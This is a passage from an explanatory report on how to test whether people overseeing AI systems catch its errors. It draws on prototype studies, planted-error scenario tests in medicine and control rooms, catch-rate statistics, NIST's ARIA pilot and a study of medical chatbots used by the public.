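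Each participant practised on an example and then imagined coming back to a task that the agent had finished. They read the answer, explored the evidence and decided whether the answer was right. In the second round, the researchers encouraged participants to think aloud, and recorded their decisions and reasons, how long they took, and what they wanted but could not find. Thinking aloud takes time and may make people more careful, so these timings are a poor guide to normal work. In the third round, thinking aloud was optional, and the researchers stopped timing when the participant made a decision.

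The last step is to revise the design. In the second round, one mock-up left a box unchecked both when the agent had found nothing about a requirement and when it had found evidence against it. Participants wanted to know which was the case, so the next version used a yellow question mark for "unknown" and a red cross for "contradicted".

### When overseers go back to their old job

Faas, Kerstan and colleagues (2025), in *Design Considerations for Human Oversight of AI*, used prototypes even earlier, to find out what overseers would want. They recruited 12 people with grading experience, half from computer science and half from psychology, and divided them into four groups that each met for two two-hour sessions. In the first session, participants had 20 minutes to check 82 test answers that a language model had graded, about 15 seconds per answer. They discussed how it had gone, and in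 the second session they built paper mock-ups of the interface they wanted.

In all four groups, people started grading the answers themselves and comparing their marks with the AI's, which they found slow and frustrating. One participant had understood that the job was to oversee the AI, but the layout of the answers brought back old grading habits. A prototype can expose this sort of fault with little effort. A catch rate would have shown that these overseers were struggling, but not that the page layout was part of the reason.

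On reflection, participants preferred to check only some of the answers, but they disagreed about which. One had concentrated on answers with full marks, because errors there would be easy to find, but felt bad because every correction took points away from a student. Another looked for students whom the AI had marked too harshly, and found that more satisfying. These strategies catch opposite kinds of error, so if overseers come to favour the more pleasant one, they will correct marks that are too harsh but miss those that are too generous.

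Two groups left the accept and reject buttons for individual answers out of their mock-ups and kept only a button to finish the task. That would discourage people from grading everything again, but they would also check only a sample of the grades instead of approving each one, so most grades would take effect without a person seeing them. Before building such a system, a university would have to decide whether its rules allow this. Another group added a cartoon penguin that danced or smiled when a good answer came up. It might make the work more fun, but it would also influence graders' opinion of an answer before they had read it.

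Faas and colleagues turned the results into twelve considerations for designers, such as variety, feedback and contact with colleagues. They offer these as points for reflection, because improving one can make another worse. The workshops are good evidence of what these graders found difficult, but nobody tested how many errors people caught with the paper interfaces, so the evidence that the proposed solutions would work is weak.

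### An interface that made people faster and more confident

The agent study shows that people can like a design that doesn't help them check an agent's work better. In the first round, participants used the working version of Magentic-UI on three tasks at once. One task was to calculate how much a family would save with annual passes to the Seattle Aquarium. Ten of the twelve completed attempts gave a wrong answer. In six, the agent had failed to find the youth price and estimated it, and only three of the participants noticed. Participants complained that the log was long and repetitive.

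For the second round, Grunde-McLaughlin and colleagues mocked up three shorter summaries: a flowchart of the agent's actions, a written explanation with links to the evidence, and a list of the task's requirements and the agent's assumptions. When the agent's answer was wrong, participants judged it correctly 39% of the time with the flowchart, 52% with the written explanation and 65% with the list. Each design was tested on different tasks, so easier questions may explain some of the gap. The participants' explanations were more informative than these percentages. People who accepted a wrong answer often said that the agent's process looked reasonable, and the flowchart showed them little besides that process.

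The third round compared the original log with a new interface built around the list, with each requirement linked to the relevant part of the log. Twelve new participants each judged four answers with either version. The counts below are calculated from the published averages.

| | Original log | New interface |
|---|---|---|
| Wrong answers caught, of 24 | 13 | 13 |
| Right answers rejected, of 24 | 2 | 0 |
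| Average time to catch an error | 271 seconds | 230 seconds |
| Confidence when accepting a wrong answer (1 to 7) | 3.6 | 4.8 |

Overall accuracy rose from 73% to 77%, but only because nobody rejected a right answer with the new interface. People caught 54% of the errors with either interface. They seem to have found errors faster with the new one, though the confidence interval for that difference includes zero. More worryingly, people who missed an error were more confident with the new interface, and someone who feels sure has little reason to look again. The researchers suspect that the green check marks caused this. Some of the marks were wrong because the agent's log was wrong. By the hypothesis test that Woods proposes, the design succeeded on speed, if the difference is real, but did not help people catch more errors, which was its purpose.

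### What eight tutors found out in three months

Some faults take weeks to appear. In *What UI Design Can Do For "Good" Oversight Work*, Faas, Dargasz and colleagues (2026) followed eight tutors on a university statistics course in Germany for a whole lecture period. An AI learning assistant helped the 159 students with exercises, and each tutor read anonymised chat logs and wrote feedback on at least five conversations a week. One researcher sat in on twelve weekly meetings. The team also ran two workshops and gave out four questionnaires.

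The tutors soon found the work repetitive and could not tell whether their feedback made any difference. In week 9, the researchers introduced six changes based partly on the considerations from the earlier workshops. The tutors worked with these changes for about three weeks.

| Change | What happened |
|---|---|
| Filter for choosing which chats to review | Tutors valued it, and it made the work less monotonous |
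| Page for sharing chats with other tutors | It created a sense of community, and some tutors wanted to include students |
| Comments on the tutors' own feedback | Useful, but too infrequent |
| Button to save a chat for later | Little needed for planning work, but one tutor used it to collect cases to discuss with colleagues |
| Messages to students | They did little to connect tutors with students, who could not reply, but allowed more targeted corrections |
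| One revision of the AI's instructions, based on the tutors' feedback | It made the purpose of the work clearer, but tutors wanted continuous changes |

In the final workshop, all eight tutors still called the task repetitive and doubted the effect of their feedback. The filter could spare them the dullest chats, but the work still consisted of reading chats. Their feedback changed the assistant only once all term, because the lecturer wanted to check its quality before letting it affect students. That was a sensible precaution, but it left the tutors with very little power over the system, and a better screen could not change that.

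The tutors also had no shared standard for how the assistant should behave. One tutor noticed having criticised something in one chat and taken the opposite view in another. An interface can show tutors where they disagree, but Faas and colleagues argue that someone in charge has to decide what the assistant should do. Otherwise, whoever is reading the chat decides.

A one-hour session would probably have missed much of this. In the early weekly meetings, tutors seemed to find meaning in improving the assistant, but they mentioned the task less as the term went on. They had also been sharing anonymised chats through private channels before the sharing page existed, the sort of workaround Woods tells designers to look for.

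The questionnaires did not always match what tutors said in the workshops. Most tutors felt more competent at the task after the changes. They praised the sharing page, but all but one rated the work as equally sociable or less sociable than before. The researchers suggest that a little contact with colleagues made tutors more aware of how little they had. There were only eight tutors and exams were approaching, so the ratings could also have changed for other reasons.

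### What prototypes cannot show

Small groups are good at revealing common faults. If a fault affects a share p of users, the chance that it affects at least one of n participants is 1 − (1 − p)ⁿ. With 12 participants, a fault that affects one user in five has a 93% chance of appearing, while one that affects one user in fifty has only a 22% chance. The tester still has to notice the fault when it appears.

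If the AI is wrong in 5% of cases, a session with four cases will include an error less than one time in five, so testers have to add errors. But by the threshold formula given earlier, an overseer should reject outputs much more readily when half of them are wrong than when 5% are. A participant who realises that the session is full of errors may therefore well reject outputs that they would let through at work.

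The stakes in a prototype test also differ from those in everyday use. Participants in the agent study's third round could use the browser freely, and many did the task again themselves. Several said they would not go to that trouble in everyday life, when people often leave an agent running while they do something else. An hour with a mock-up can't show what happens at the end of a long shift, or how the effect of AI help changes with repeated use.

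A catch rate from a prototype session is therefore a rough indication at best. The 13 errors caught out of 24 give a 95% confidence interval of about 35% to 72%, even before accounting for the same people having made several of the judgements. The sensitivity measure, d′, is no more stable. With the correction for small counts, it rises from about 1.4 with the original log to 2.2 with the new interface, entirely because of two rejected answers. The tutor study lasted much longer, but it could not produce a catch rate because the tutors had no agreed standard for which of the assistant's responses were wrong.

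## Scenario tests with real operators and planted errors

A scenario test with enough prepared cases can measure what share of the AI's errors people catch, which a prototype session cannot. The participants do the job being tested or are training for it. The testers either plant errors or choose cases on which the system has already failed. Testers can also, without harming anyone, make the AI fail far more often than it would in real use.

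### Control rooms as the older model

Nuclear regulators developed a procedure for such tests long before anyone applied one to modern AI. *Integrated System Validation* (O'Hara, Stubler and colleagues, 1997) set out a method for the US Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC). NRC staff now review control rooms against the *Human Factors Engineering Program Review Model*, or NUREG-0711. Under its 2012 revision, working crews operate a full-scope simulator, which runs on a model of the plant and reproduces the control room, including the noise of the air handling. The test covers hardware, software, procedures and people together.

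Much of the guidance is meant to stop a company from making its own test too easy. The crews should be licensed operators rather than engineers or trainers, and should not be picked for their skill. Nobody from the design organisation or from earlier evaluations should take part. The crews should train until their performance stops improving, but not on the test scenarios. The company should not favour textbook cases or scenarios that it expects to go well or finds easy to set up. It should include heavy workloads, sudden changes in workload, and situations designed to provoke mistakes, to see whether crews recover.

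In one of the NRC's examples, a tube ruptures in a steam generator while the radiation monitors that would normally reveal it have failed. The operators see only slight changes in pressure and water level, which could have other causes. Their procedures may let them treat the symptoms, but they have to understand the plant to work out the cause. Someone overseeing an AI faces a similar problem when an output is wrong and the usual warning sign is missing.

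For each scenario, the company says in advance which measures decide whether the design passes and which only help to explain the result. It has to resolve any failure on a pass/fail measure before the design is accepted. The NRC also asks for a margin of error, since performance may vary more in a real plant than in the test. It also asks for a written account of the test's limits and notes, for example, that a simulator may lack the conflict between productivity and safety that operators face at work.

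This model's weakness is its small number of crews. Randomisation removes bias only when there are many crews, so the NRC advises against assigning scenarios at random and asks companies to balance the assignments by hand. Such a test can show that a crew cannot manage a particular failure, but it will not give a precise catch rate.

### Choosing the cases and planting the errors

Cases should range from routine to difficult, and testers should vary the quality of the AI's output independently of difficulty. If the AI is wrong only on hard cases, testers can't tell whether overseers missed the errors because of the AI or because the cases were hard. A simple layout has easy, medium and hard cases, with good, mediocre and wrong outputs at each level. For a patient who is about to deteriorate, the three outputs might be risk scores of 95%, 50% and 5%. Operators work in several configurations,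 including one without AI. Testers rotate the cases so that each appears in every configuration, but no operator sees the same case twice.

Planted errors should resemble the errors the real system makes, so the best source is old cases that the system got wrong. If there are too few, testers have to invent some, and invented errors may be cruder and easier to spot than real ones. The briefing should not reveal that the test is about catching errors, and it should describe the AI in the same terms as normal training.

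The test of 27 radiologists mentioned earlier shows how testers can recreate the trust that a good system earns. For each mammogram, the system suggested a category on BI-RADS, the standard scale for how suspicious a breast image looks. According to the review *Augmentation or erosion?*, the first 10 suggestions were all correct, to establish the system's credibility, and 12 of the next 40 were wrong.

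| Radiologists' experience | Rated correctly, AI right | Rated correctly, AI wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Inexperienced | 79.7% | 19.8% |
| Moderate | 81.3% | 24.8% |
| Very experienced | 82.3% | 45.5% |

Testers should report results separately for cases where the AI is right and cases where it is wrong, never only as an average. When the AI is wrong, very experienced readers are right more than twice as often as inexperienced ones, but an average can hide this difference. If the AI were wrong in 5% of cases and the rates in the table still held, inexperienced readers would be right in 76.7% of all cases and very experienced readers in 80.5%. A manager who saw only those averages might reasonably conclude that experience hardly matters.

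The rates may not carry over to a clinic. The researchers made up the suggestions, although the radiologists believed they came from a new AI product. In the main set, 30% of the suggestions were wrong. Hardly any hospital would keep a system that was wrong that often, and people may check a more reliable one less.

Testers also have to decide which response counts as catching an error. In *The Influence of Large Language Model-Generated Artificial Intelligence Risk Estimates*, trainee radiologists saw wrong estimates of cancer risk. In 19.4% of the cases where they chose the right BI-RADS category, they still changed the patient's management to follow the AI. They chose the wrong category but the right management in only 4.3% of evaluations. If a test scored only the category, it would have recorded many of the errors that changed management as caught, even though the patients would have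 received the wrong care.

### Joint Activity Testing

Dane Morey, Michael Rayo and David Woods of Ohio State University have been developing a form of scenario test called Joint Activity Testing since 2020. *Joint Activity Testing (JAT)*, by Morey and Rayo, describes the main idea as measuring how well people and machines perform together as the challenge increases. Testers plot performance against difficulty and examine the shape of the curve, because two configurations may have the same average even though one declines gradually and the other collapses on the hardest cases. Morey and Rayo hope to use the curve to anticipate scenarios that nobody has tested. A curve that is already falling steeply is a warning, but a flat one is weaker evidence of safety, because performance may collapse just beyond the hardest case tested.

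Their largest study, published in 2025, had 462 participants: 450 nursing students, mostly undergraduates, and 12 licensed nurses. According to Ohio State University's *How AI support can go wrong in safety-critical settings* (2025), they played the part of nurses monitoring patients remotely. Each reviewed ten historical intensive-care cases on a display of vital signs, laboratory results and demographic details. There were four configurations:

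- no AI assistance
- a predicted percentage chance that the patient would need emergency care
- AI annotations highlighting relevant data
- the prediction and the annotations together

Participants rated their concern for each patient, up to 10. They did well if they gave high ratings to patients heading for an emergency and low ratings to the others. The three researchers report in AI Frontiers' *How AI Can Degrade Human Performance in High-Stakes Settings* (2025) that participants did 53% to 67% better with AI than without it when its predictions were most correct, and 96% to 120% worse when they were most misleading.

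The researchers calculated these percentages by dividing the change in participants' concern by how well participants had distinguished emergency from non-emergency patients without AI. The figures are not percentages of patients or of right answers. Suppose that, without AI, participants gave emergency patients an average rating of 7 and the others 4, a gap of 3 points. A 60% improvement would mean that the prediction moved their concern 1.8 points in the right direction. At 100% worse, it would move their concern 3 points in the wrong direction, so a patient heading for an emergency would get a 4, the normal rating for a stable patient. Performance can fall by more than 100% because concern can move by more than the original gap. At 120% worse, the same patient would get a 3.4.

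Adding the annotations to a prediction did not significantly change the results, and the annotations alone had an effect similar to the prediction's but weaker. The researchers had expected the annotations to help more, because participants could use the highlighted data to check the prediction. Rayo said the solid red bar showing the prediction "swept everything else away".

Testing the nurses and the algorithm separately would have been misleading. The algorithm struggled with some cases that participants handled easily without it, so the two seemed to complement each other. But when participants saw a misleading prediction on those easy cases, they consistently mistook emergencies for non-emergencies and vice versa. Follow-up analyses suggested that they were still trying but could not reliably tell when the prediction was wrong.

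The study is strong evidence about nursing students but much weaker evidence about experienced nurses, because only 12 experienced nurses took part. The headline figures describe the best and worst predictions, and most predictions in actual use would fall between them. Participants could only rate their concern, whereas a nurse on a ward can go and look at the patient.

Other tests have found smaller losses. In *Pediatric Autism Diagnosis Accuracy and Confidence*, clinicians were right 62.5% of the time when the AI suggested the correct diagnosis and 40.0% when it did not. *AI Assistance for Human Review of Default Judgments* (2026) covers court rulings that claimants can win when the other side does not respond. Reviewers checked these cases with an AI that was more accurate than unassisted reviewers on every legal requirement. They caught most of its wrong recommendations, and the gains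 from good advice outweighed the losses from bad advice. This may be because reviewers can check a legal filing against the rules, while nobody can yet check a prediction about a patient's next few hours.

A high catch rate does not guarantee a good overall result. *Human–AI interaction in a cancer-enriched double-reading breast screening cohort* compared second readers working after an AI first reader with those working after a human one. When the first opinion was wrong, the second readers' odds of reaching the right final decision were about twice as high if it came from the AI. But the AI raised more false alarms, and final accuracy was lower with the AI as first reader (80.8%) than with a human (85.0%).

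### An AI that got worse during the test

A system can also deteriorate while people are using it, for example after a faulty update. *A human in the loop is not a control* (Neely, 2026) describes a trial, published in npj Digital Medicine in November 2026, that tested whether physicians would notice. In the trial, 48 physicians classified heart sounds with help from an AI. The researchers lowered the AI's accuracy in steps from 90% to 60%, 50% and finally 0%. The physicians' accuracy fell from about 81% to about 58%.

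At the start of the trial, the AI alone scored 90% and physicians scored 9 points lower, so they must have rejected a fair number of right answers. In the last block, every AI answer was wrong, so every right answer from a physician was a caught error. Physicians scored 58% in that block, so they resisted the AI much of the time but let through about two errors in five.

Only 6 of the 48 physicians (12.5%) volunteered that the system had got worse, and 18 (37.5%) said so when asked directly. Physicians can reject individual answers without concluding that the system is faulty. A missed error affects one patient, but if nobody reports the fault, the hospital keeps using the system. The researchers favour monitoring by the organisation, which can see patterns across thousands of decisions that no single physician could.

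They rightly call their results initial evidence. The trial was a laboratory task involving one diagnostic skill, and 38% of the physicians were still in training. Most real failures are less abrupt than the one in the trial. In the last block, the researchers also mismatched the sounds and the visual cues, so the cases may have become harder just as the AI became useless. The AI's accuracy also fell in a fixed order, so tiredness could have contributed to the drop in the physicians' performance. A comparison group working through the same cases with an AI that stayed at 90% accuracy would separate these explanations.

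Neely doubts that a credit officer or a junior lawyer approving fifty outputs a day would do better than physicians who knew they were in an experiment. He may be right as far as tiredness and attention are concerned. But the results from default judgments suggest that how well overseers do also depends on how easily they can check the output, and a loan file may be easier to check than a heart murmur.

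### Judging before seeing the AI's answer

A popular remedy for automation bias is to have people record their own judgement before they see the AI's. This is one of several "cognitive forcing" techniques, which interrupt automatic acceptance. Others make people wait for the AI's answer or its explanation. Adam Hart's case shows why forming a judgement first could help, since he already had his own view to weigh against the alert.

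Early evidence was encouraging. *To Trust or to Think* (Buçinca et al., 2021) tested three forcing designs in an experiment with 199 people. Those who used the designs accepted fewer wrong suggestions than those who only saw the AI's answer with an explanation. The designs helped people who enjoy effortful thinking the most. *Who Goes First?* (Fogliato et al., 2022) found in a radiology experiment that recording a provisional decision before seeing the AI's advice did not lengthen the task, which removes one practical objection.

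But *Explanations Can Reduce Overreliance on AI Systems During Decision-Making* (2022) points out that the forcing designs in the 2021 experiment also made people reject more correct suggestions, so they did not do significantly better than people without AI. That looks more like a change in the criterion than an increase in d′.

Later results are less favourable. *AI Watchdog* (2026) cites an experiment in which 373 participants judged psychiatric patients' risk of violence. Three forcing techniques failed to reduce bias from AI recommendations, and they worked especially poorly for people who dislike effortful thinking, who may need the most help. In the heart-sound trial, physicians who judged first did no better overall than those who saw the AI's answer first. In the last block, those who judged first scored 52%, against 65% for the others.

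With only 48 physicians, the 13-point gap is weak evidence that judging first does harm, and better evidence that it does not reliably help. A first judgement protects people only if it is reasonably good, and many physicians may have started from a poor one because the sights and sounds conflicted. Testers should therefore treat judging first as a separate configuration. Its false override rate will help show whether people have become better at telling good advice from bad or just more reluctant to change their minds.

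### When overseers know that the advice discriminates

Participants in the hiring and lending experiment mentioned earlier, which the European Commission's research centre ran, knew about the fault in advance, whereas overseers in the other experiments so far had to find the errors. Gaudeul, Arrigoni and colleagues recruited 1,411 hiring and banking professionals in Italy and Germany in 2023 (*Understanding the Impact of Human Oversight on Discriminatory Outcomes in AI-Supported Decision-Making*). The experiment used stand-ins for real jobs and bank loans.

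The researchers first paid 528 members of the public to act as applicants. The applicants added up numbers for five minutes, which stood in for work, and played a game in which they received money and decided how much to pay back, which stood in for a loan. The researchers used the results to train AI systems to predict who would do well. The "fair" systems did not take gender or nationality into account. The two "generic" systems did, and both strongly favoured men and, to a lesser extent, Germans.

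Each professional then chose between applicants in 12 pairs, either alone (460 people), with a fair AI (474) or with a generic AI (477). Those with an AI could see how much weight it gave to each characteristic. The researchers told people with the fair AI that relying on it would not lead them to discriminate, and people with the generic AI that it might. Each professional earned a few euros, and the amount depended on how many sums one of their chosen applicants had solved or how much that applicant had paid back.

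The participants followed the fair and the discriminatory advice equally often, but they didn't follow either very closely. Even when the AI graded one applicant two steps above the other, they chose that applicant only about 55% of the time, compared with the 50% expected by chance. Gaudeul and colleagues conclude that the participants showed algorithm aversion, a reluctance to use AI advice, rather than automation bias.

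The discriminatory advice still had an effect. Without AI, the professionals tended to favour women and Germans. With the fair AI, the preference for women disappeared, and with the generic AI, it turned into a preference for men. The generic AI also led to discrimination against Italians. An AI can therefore change who gets chosen across hundreds of decisions even if people often ignore it, and the override rate alone would not have revealed this effect.

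The Commission's summary, EU Policy Lab's *Understanding the impact of Human-AI interaction on discrimination* (2025), concludes that human oversight alone is insufficient to prevent discrimination. The experiment supports this, but the payment scheme probably contributed to the result. Most participants would have earned more by always following the AI, whether it was fair or generic, and nobody paid them to be fair. The experiment therefore mostly tested the overseers' intentions, the last of the four conditions for effective oversight, rather than their ability to detect a fault. Many real recruiters face a similar incentive. In follow-up interviews with 13 volunteers, participants asked for clearer guidance on when to override the AI and noted the lack of feedback on how their decisions had turned out.

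### How many planted errors are enough

To be 95% confident that its overseers catch more than 95% of errors, a hospital needs to test them on 59 errors with no miss. If their true catch rate were exactly 95%, the chance of catching n errors in a row would be 0.95ⁿ, which is 5.1% for 58 errors and 4.9% for 59. A perfect score on 59 would therefore happen less than one time in twenty if the true rate were 95% or lower. Showing a catch rate above 90% takes 29 errors with no miss, and showing one above 99% takes 299.

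A test that allows no misses will fail many good overseers. Someone who catches 99% of errors has only a 55% chance of catching 59 in a row. Testers can allow a few misses if they plant more errors and decide beforehand how many misses to allow.

| Misses allowed | Planted errors needed | Chance of passing with a true catch rate of 97% | Chance of passing with a true catch rate of 99% |
|---|---|---|---|
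| 0 | 59 | 17% | 55% |
| 1 | 93 | 23% | 76% |
| 2 | 124 | 28% | 87% |

The overseers also need to review correct outputs. If 5% of outputs are wrong, a test with 59 errors needs 1,180 cases, which take about 39 hours to review at two minutes each. If half are wrong, 118 cases are enough and take four hours, but people may notice how many errors there are, as they did in a prototype session. Dividing a realistic mix of correct and wrong outputs among many overseers keeps each session short.

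The errors also need to be spread out because the calculation assumes that each catch is independent, and catches by the same person are not. Suppose four in five overseers catch every error, while the rest have stopped reading and catch none. The average catch rate is 80%, but a tester who picks one overseer at random and plants 59 errors has an 80% chance of seeing a perfect score. That score would show that this person is attentive, but it would be very weak evidence about the other overseers.

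Statisticians make an approximate correction for this:

effective number of errors = total errors ÷ [1 + (m − 1) × ρ]

Here m is the number of errors each overseer sees, and ρ measures how alike one person's results are, from 0 (no more alike than different people's) to 1 (all the same). If six overseers see ten errors each and ρ is 0.2, the 60 errors count for only about 21 independent ones. A perfect score would then support a catch rate above about 87%, not 95%. To support 95% with ten errors each, the hospital would need 17 overseers. Longer sessions could reduce that number, but it would still need at least 12, because at this ρ one overseer can't count for more than five independent errors. Testers can't estimate ρ from a perfect score, because nobody's results differ, so they have to estimate it from a pilot or an earlier test.

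The same problem arises when many people see the same errors. The 462 participants in the nursing study produced thousands of ratings, but each person rated only ten cases. If everyone sees the same ten patients, adding a hundred participants makes the estimates for those patients more precise, but researchers learn little about how nurses would do with other patients.

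## Automated tests compared with tests on ordinary users

In a scenario test, the testers decide what information the AI receives, whereas members of the public who ask a chatbot for help decide that themselves and may leave out an important detail. They also choose what to ask next, when to stop and whether to act on the answer. Automated tests send fixed prompts to an AI and score the replies, so they involve none of these choices. These tests are cheap and easy to repeat, but their results can differ a lot from what happens when people use the same system.

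### Three ways of testing the same chatbot

NIST's programme for Assessing Risks and Impacts of AI (ARIA) compared the two approaches in a pilot called ARIA 0.1. According to Amironesei, Godil and colleagues (2025), in *Assessing Risks and Impacts of AI (ARIA)*, five organisations submitted seven applications. Each was a chatbot for one or more of three tasks: discussing a TV series without giving away the plot, planning meals around someone's diet, and planning a trip. NIST tested them at three levels:

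- model testing, with a fixed set of prompts
- red teaming, in which people try to make the application break its rules
- field testing, in which people use the application for their own purposes

The scripted prompts in NIST (2025) can't adapt to the application's replies as a person can. All eight prompts for the meal planner are about hamburgers and hot dogs for the Fourth of July. The requests include a vegetarian version, then one for under $50, and later one that suits a nut allergy and one that is "the more raw, the better". Two prompts begin with "Actually, this is what I meant", regardless of what the application has just replied. Field testers planned a meal around their own diet or preferences, could rephrase a request if they got a bad recipe, and continued until they felt they had what they needed.

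### From questionnaires to a risk score

Annotators read the dialogues and answered set questions, such as whether the application had broken a rule or given out-of-date information. Field testers rated how helpful, accurate, complete and satisfying the information was. *Branching Out* (Greenberg, Hall and colleagues, 2025) explains how NIST combined these answers for three of the applications, using 19 field testers and 51 red teamers.

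They converted every answer to a scale from 0 to 10, where higher numbers mean more risk. If the conversion is linear, a helpfulness rating of 6 out of 7 becomes 1.67. For each level, they then combined the answers into one score for the annotators and one for the testers, and averaged the two. Model testing had no human testers, so its score came from annotators alone. The application's overall score is the highest of its three level scores.

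For the meal planner in field testing, the annotators' score was 3.56 and the users' score was 2.03, for an average of 2.80. Its overall score was 6.30, because that was its score in model testing.

Using the median instead of the mean can change the result considerably. In field testing, NIST took the median score of the users' questionnaire items. For the TV application, the five items scored 5.00, 5.00, 5.00, 1.67 and 0, so the median was 5.00, but the mean would have been 3.33. Using the mean would have lowered the application's overall score from 4.29, which came from field testing, to 3.55, which would have come from red teaming.

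### What changed when people replaced the script

Some of the published scores rose and others fell. The last row of this table is calculated from the published item scores for only the five questions that annotators answered in both model testing and field testing.

| Risk score (0 to 10) | Meal planner | TV application | Travel planner |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fixed prompts | 6.30 | 2.29 | 0.72 |
| Adversarial testers | 3.39 | 3.55 | 2.88 |
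| Ordinary users | 2.80 | 4.29 | 2.36 |
| Ordinary users, annotators' answers to the five shared questions | 2.84 | 2.88 | 2.13 |

The meal planner did much better with users than with the script. Greenberg and colleagues suggest that users may have missed faults that annotators spotted, that the model may perform poorly on automated prompts, or that the prompts may not resemble the way people plan meals. Users missing faults cannot fully explain the gap, because annotators also found fewer problems in the users' dialogues. The script may well have been unrepresentative, but the high score with users also came from a small sample.

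On the five shared questions, the TV application's score rose only from 2.29 to 2.88 with users, where higher is worse. Most of the much larger published increase therefore came from the users' own ratings and from two extra questions that annotators answered about the field dialogues. All three applications scored about 7.4 on one of those extra questions, about low-value information, so a tester can learn little about any one application from it. Before concluding that an application fails with real users, a tester should check that the same people answered the same questions at both levels of testing.

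The scores cannot be used to rank the applications, because each application combines a different model with a different task. The meal planner's 6.30 could reflect a weak model, awkward prompts or strict rules. NIST has also not yet calculated margins of error. The overall score is the highest of the scores from the three levels, so it comes from the scripted test for the meal planner but from the test on ordinary users for the TV application.

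### What the pilot leaves out about oversight

NIST chose low-stakes tasks to stand in for more serious ones. In *NIST Assessing Risks and Impacts of AI (ARIA) Pilot Evaluation Plan* (Schwartz, Fiscus and colleagues, 2024), plot spoilers represent dangerous information, such as details about biological materials. Meal planning represents the risk that a system serves some groups worse than others, and travel planning represents the risk of confident falsehoods. This lets NIST study how an application follows or breaks its rules without exposing anyone to harm.

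The substitution works less well for studying oversight. Someone who reads a spoiler loses little, so they have little reason to check carefully. The field testers were also users rather than overseers, with no caseload, no responsibility for anyone else and no instruction to look for errors. Their results are therefore weak evidence of how well trained professionals perform, which a scenario test can measure directly.

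Even so, the pilot came close to measuring whether users notice errors. In the questionnaire, TV users gave the application a score of 0 for revealing spoilers, the strongest possible denial. Annotators scored the same application 3.26 for breaking its rules. Users may have failed to recognise spoilers for a series they had not seen. But annotators also counted withholding permitted information as a violation, so the two scores do not measure the same thing.

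A better test would ask users and annotators the same question about each dialogue, then calculate what share of the violations found by annotators were also reported by users. That share would be close to a catch rate, although annotators can be wrong too. In NIST's uncalibrated judgements, they answered "unable to determine" in 111 of the 741 cases where they considered whether the application had broken a rule.

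NIST has since published more general guidance. *ARIA Evaluation Planning Manual* (Jensen, Przybocki and colleagues, 2026) sets out the components of an ARIA-style evaluation. *The TEVV-Athlon Framework for Evaluating AI Systems* (NIST, 2026), a broader draft published in August, describes a four-stage method for designing an assessment around an organisation's own objectives. TEVV stands for test, evaluation, verification and validation. The assessment consists of "Events" and "Tools", which produce data on "Blocks" related to the concepts the organisation wants to measure. This flexibility is useful because AI is used in so many ways, but an organisation that does not make oversight an objective may never test it. NIST has also drafted guidance on automated benchmarks and, in November 2026, on evaluating "uplift", which usually means how much AI adds to what people can do.

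### Medical advice for the public

The ARIA pilot did not measure whether people made better decisions with the applications. *Reliability of LLMs as medical assistants for the general public* (Bean, Payne and colleagues, 2026) measured this in a randomised experiment with 1,298 people in the UK. Three doctors wrote ten scenarios about someone who falls ill at home and agreed on the right course of action for each, from self-care to calling an ambulance. Four other doctors, who did not know the intended answers, listed the medical conditions that might be relevant.

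Participants received two scenarios each and had to choose a course of action and name the conditions behind their choice. The researchers randomly assigned them to use GPT-4o, Llama 3 or Command R+, or to a control group that could use whatever they normally would at home. Most people in the control group used a search engine or went straight to a trusted website. The researchers also gave the full scenarios directly to the models.

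The models alone named at least one relevant condition in 94.9% of cases, but people using them did so in fewer than 34.5%. The control group's odds of naming a relevant condition were 1.76 times those of people using the models. The models alone chose the right course of action in 56.3% of cases. People using them did so in less than 44.2% of cases and did not differ significantly from the control group.

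The scoring may exaggerate the gap in naming conditions. An answer needed only one match to count as correct, so longer lists were more likely to succeed, and participants named only 1.33 conditions on average. Choosing a single course of action is a fairer comparison between models and people, and the gap there was much smaller. But list length does not explain why people with a model did worse than the control group without one.

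Bean and colleagues found that useful information got lost at two points, the first of which was between the person and the model. In conversation, the models mentioned a relevant condition in only 66% to 73% of cases, depending on the model. In 16 of the 30 transcripts the researchers read, the person's first message was incomplete, though in 7 of those 16 the person supplied more symptoms later. The models were also inconsistent. Two people described the symptoms of a brain haemorrhage in very similar words, but one was told to seek emergency care and the other to lie down in a dark room.

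The second loss came when people chose among the suggestions. The models suggested an average of 2.21 conditions per conversation, and 34.0% of these were correct. Of the conditions in people's final answers, 38.7% were correct. Picking suggestions at random would have given about 34%, so people were only slightly better than chance at telling good suggestions from bad. Their d′ was probably close to zero, although some of their answers may have come from their own knowledge.

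This matters for oversight because a patient at home is often the only person who can reject a chatbot's bad advice, and these participants were poor at doing so. A doctor reviewing the same suggestions would have more knowledge to judge them by, but would still depend on what the patient had mentioned.

### Can simulated users replace real ones?

Recruiting 1,298 people is slow and expensive, so developers would like a cheaper test that predicts the same result. Bean and colleagues tried two. The first used 236 questions from MedQA, a benchmark of medical licensing exam questions, chosen to cover the conditions in their scenarios. The models' scores were largely unrelated to how well people did when using the models. In several cases, a model scored above 80% on the exam questions while people using it scored below 20% on the matching scenario.

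The second was a simulation in which GPT-4o played the patient. It received a scenario and instructions to use lay language and not invent symptoms, and it consulted one of the three models before answering.

| Who answered | Right course of action | At least one relevant condition |
|---|---|---|
| Models given the full scenario | 56.3% | 94.9% |
| Simulated users with a model | 57.3% | 60.7% |
| People with a model | under 44.2% | under 34.5% |

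The simulation reproduced some of the loss in naming conditions but none of the loss in choosing what to do. The simulated users also varied far less than real people given the same scenario. For 26 of the 30 combinations of model and scenario, the simulated users chose the right course of action in either all ten attempts or none.

A simulation could score too high on average and still be useful if it identified the scenarios that people find hard. To check this, the researchers fitted a line predicting people's score on each scenario from the simulated users' score. A slope of 1 would mean that when simulated users scored 10 points higher on one scenario than on another, people also scored 10 points higher on average. The slopes for the course of action were between 0.20 and 0.33. For naming conditions, they were between −0.17 and −0.01, so the simulation did not help identify the scenarios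 people found hard. Each slope is imprecise because it is based on only ten scenarios, but a developer could not safely have used these simulated users to decide which scenarios needed work.

One likely reason is that every simulated patient was the same model with the same instructions. *BayesBench* (2026) uses more varied simulated patients, who can report symptoms accurately, exaggerate them, play them down or insist on their own diagnosis. Some evidence suggests that such differences matter. *LLMs for Medical Consultation Are Evaluated Too Late* (2026) describes a test of ChatGPT Health in which its advice on borderline cases shifted, mostly towards less urgent care, when family or friends had played down the symptoms. More varied simulated patients may be more realistic, but a developer would need to compare them with real people before relying on them, as Bean and colleagues did with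 theirs.

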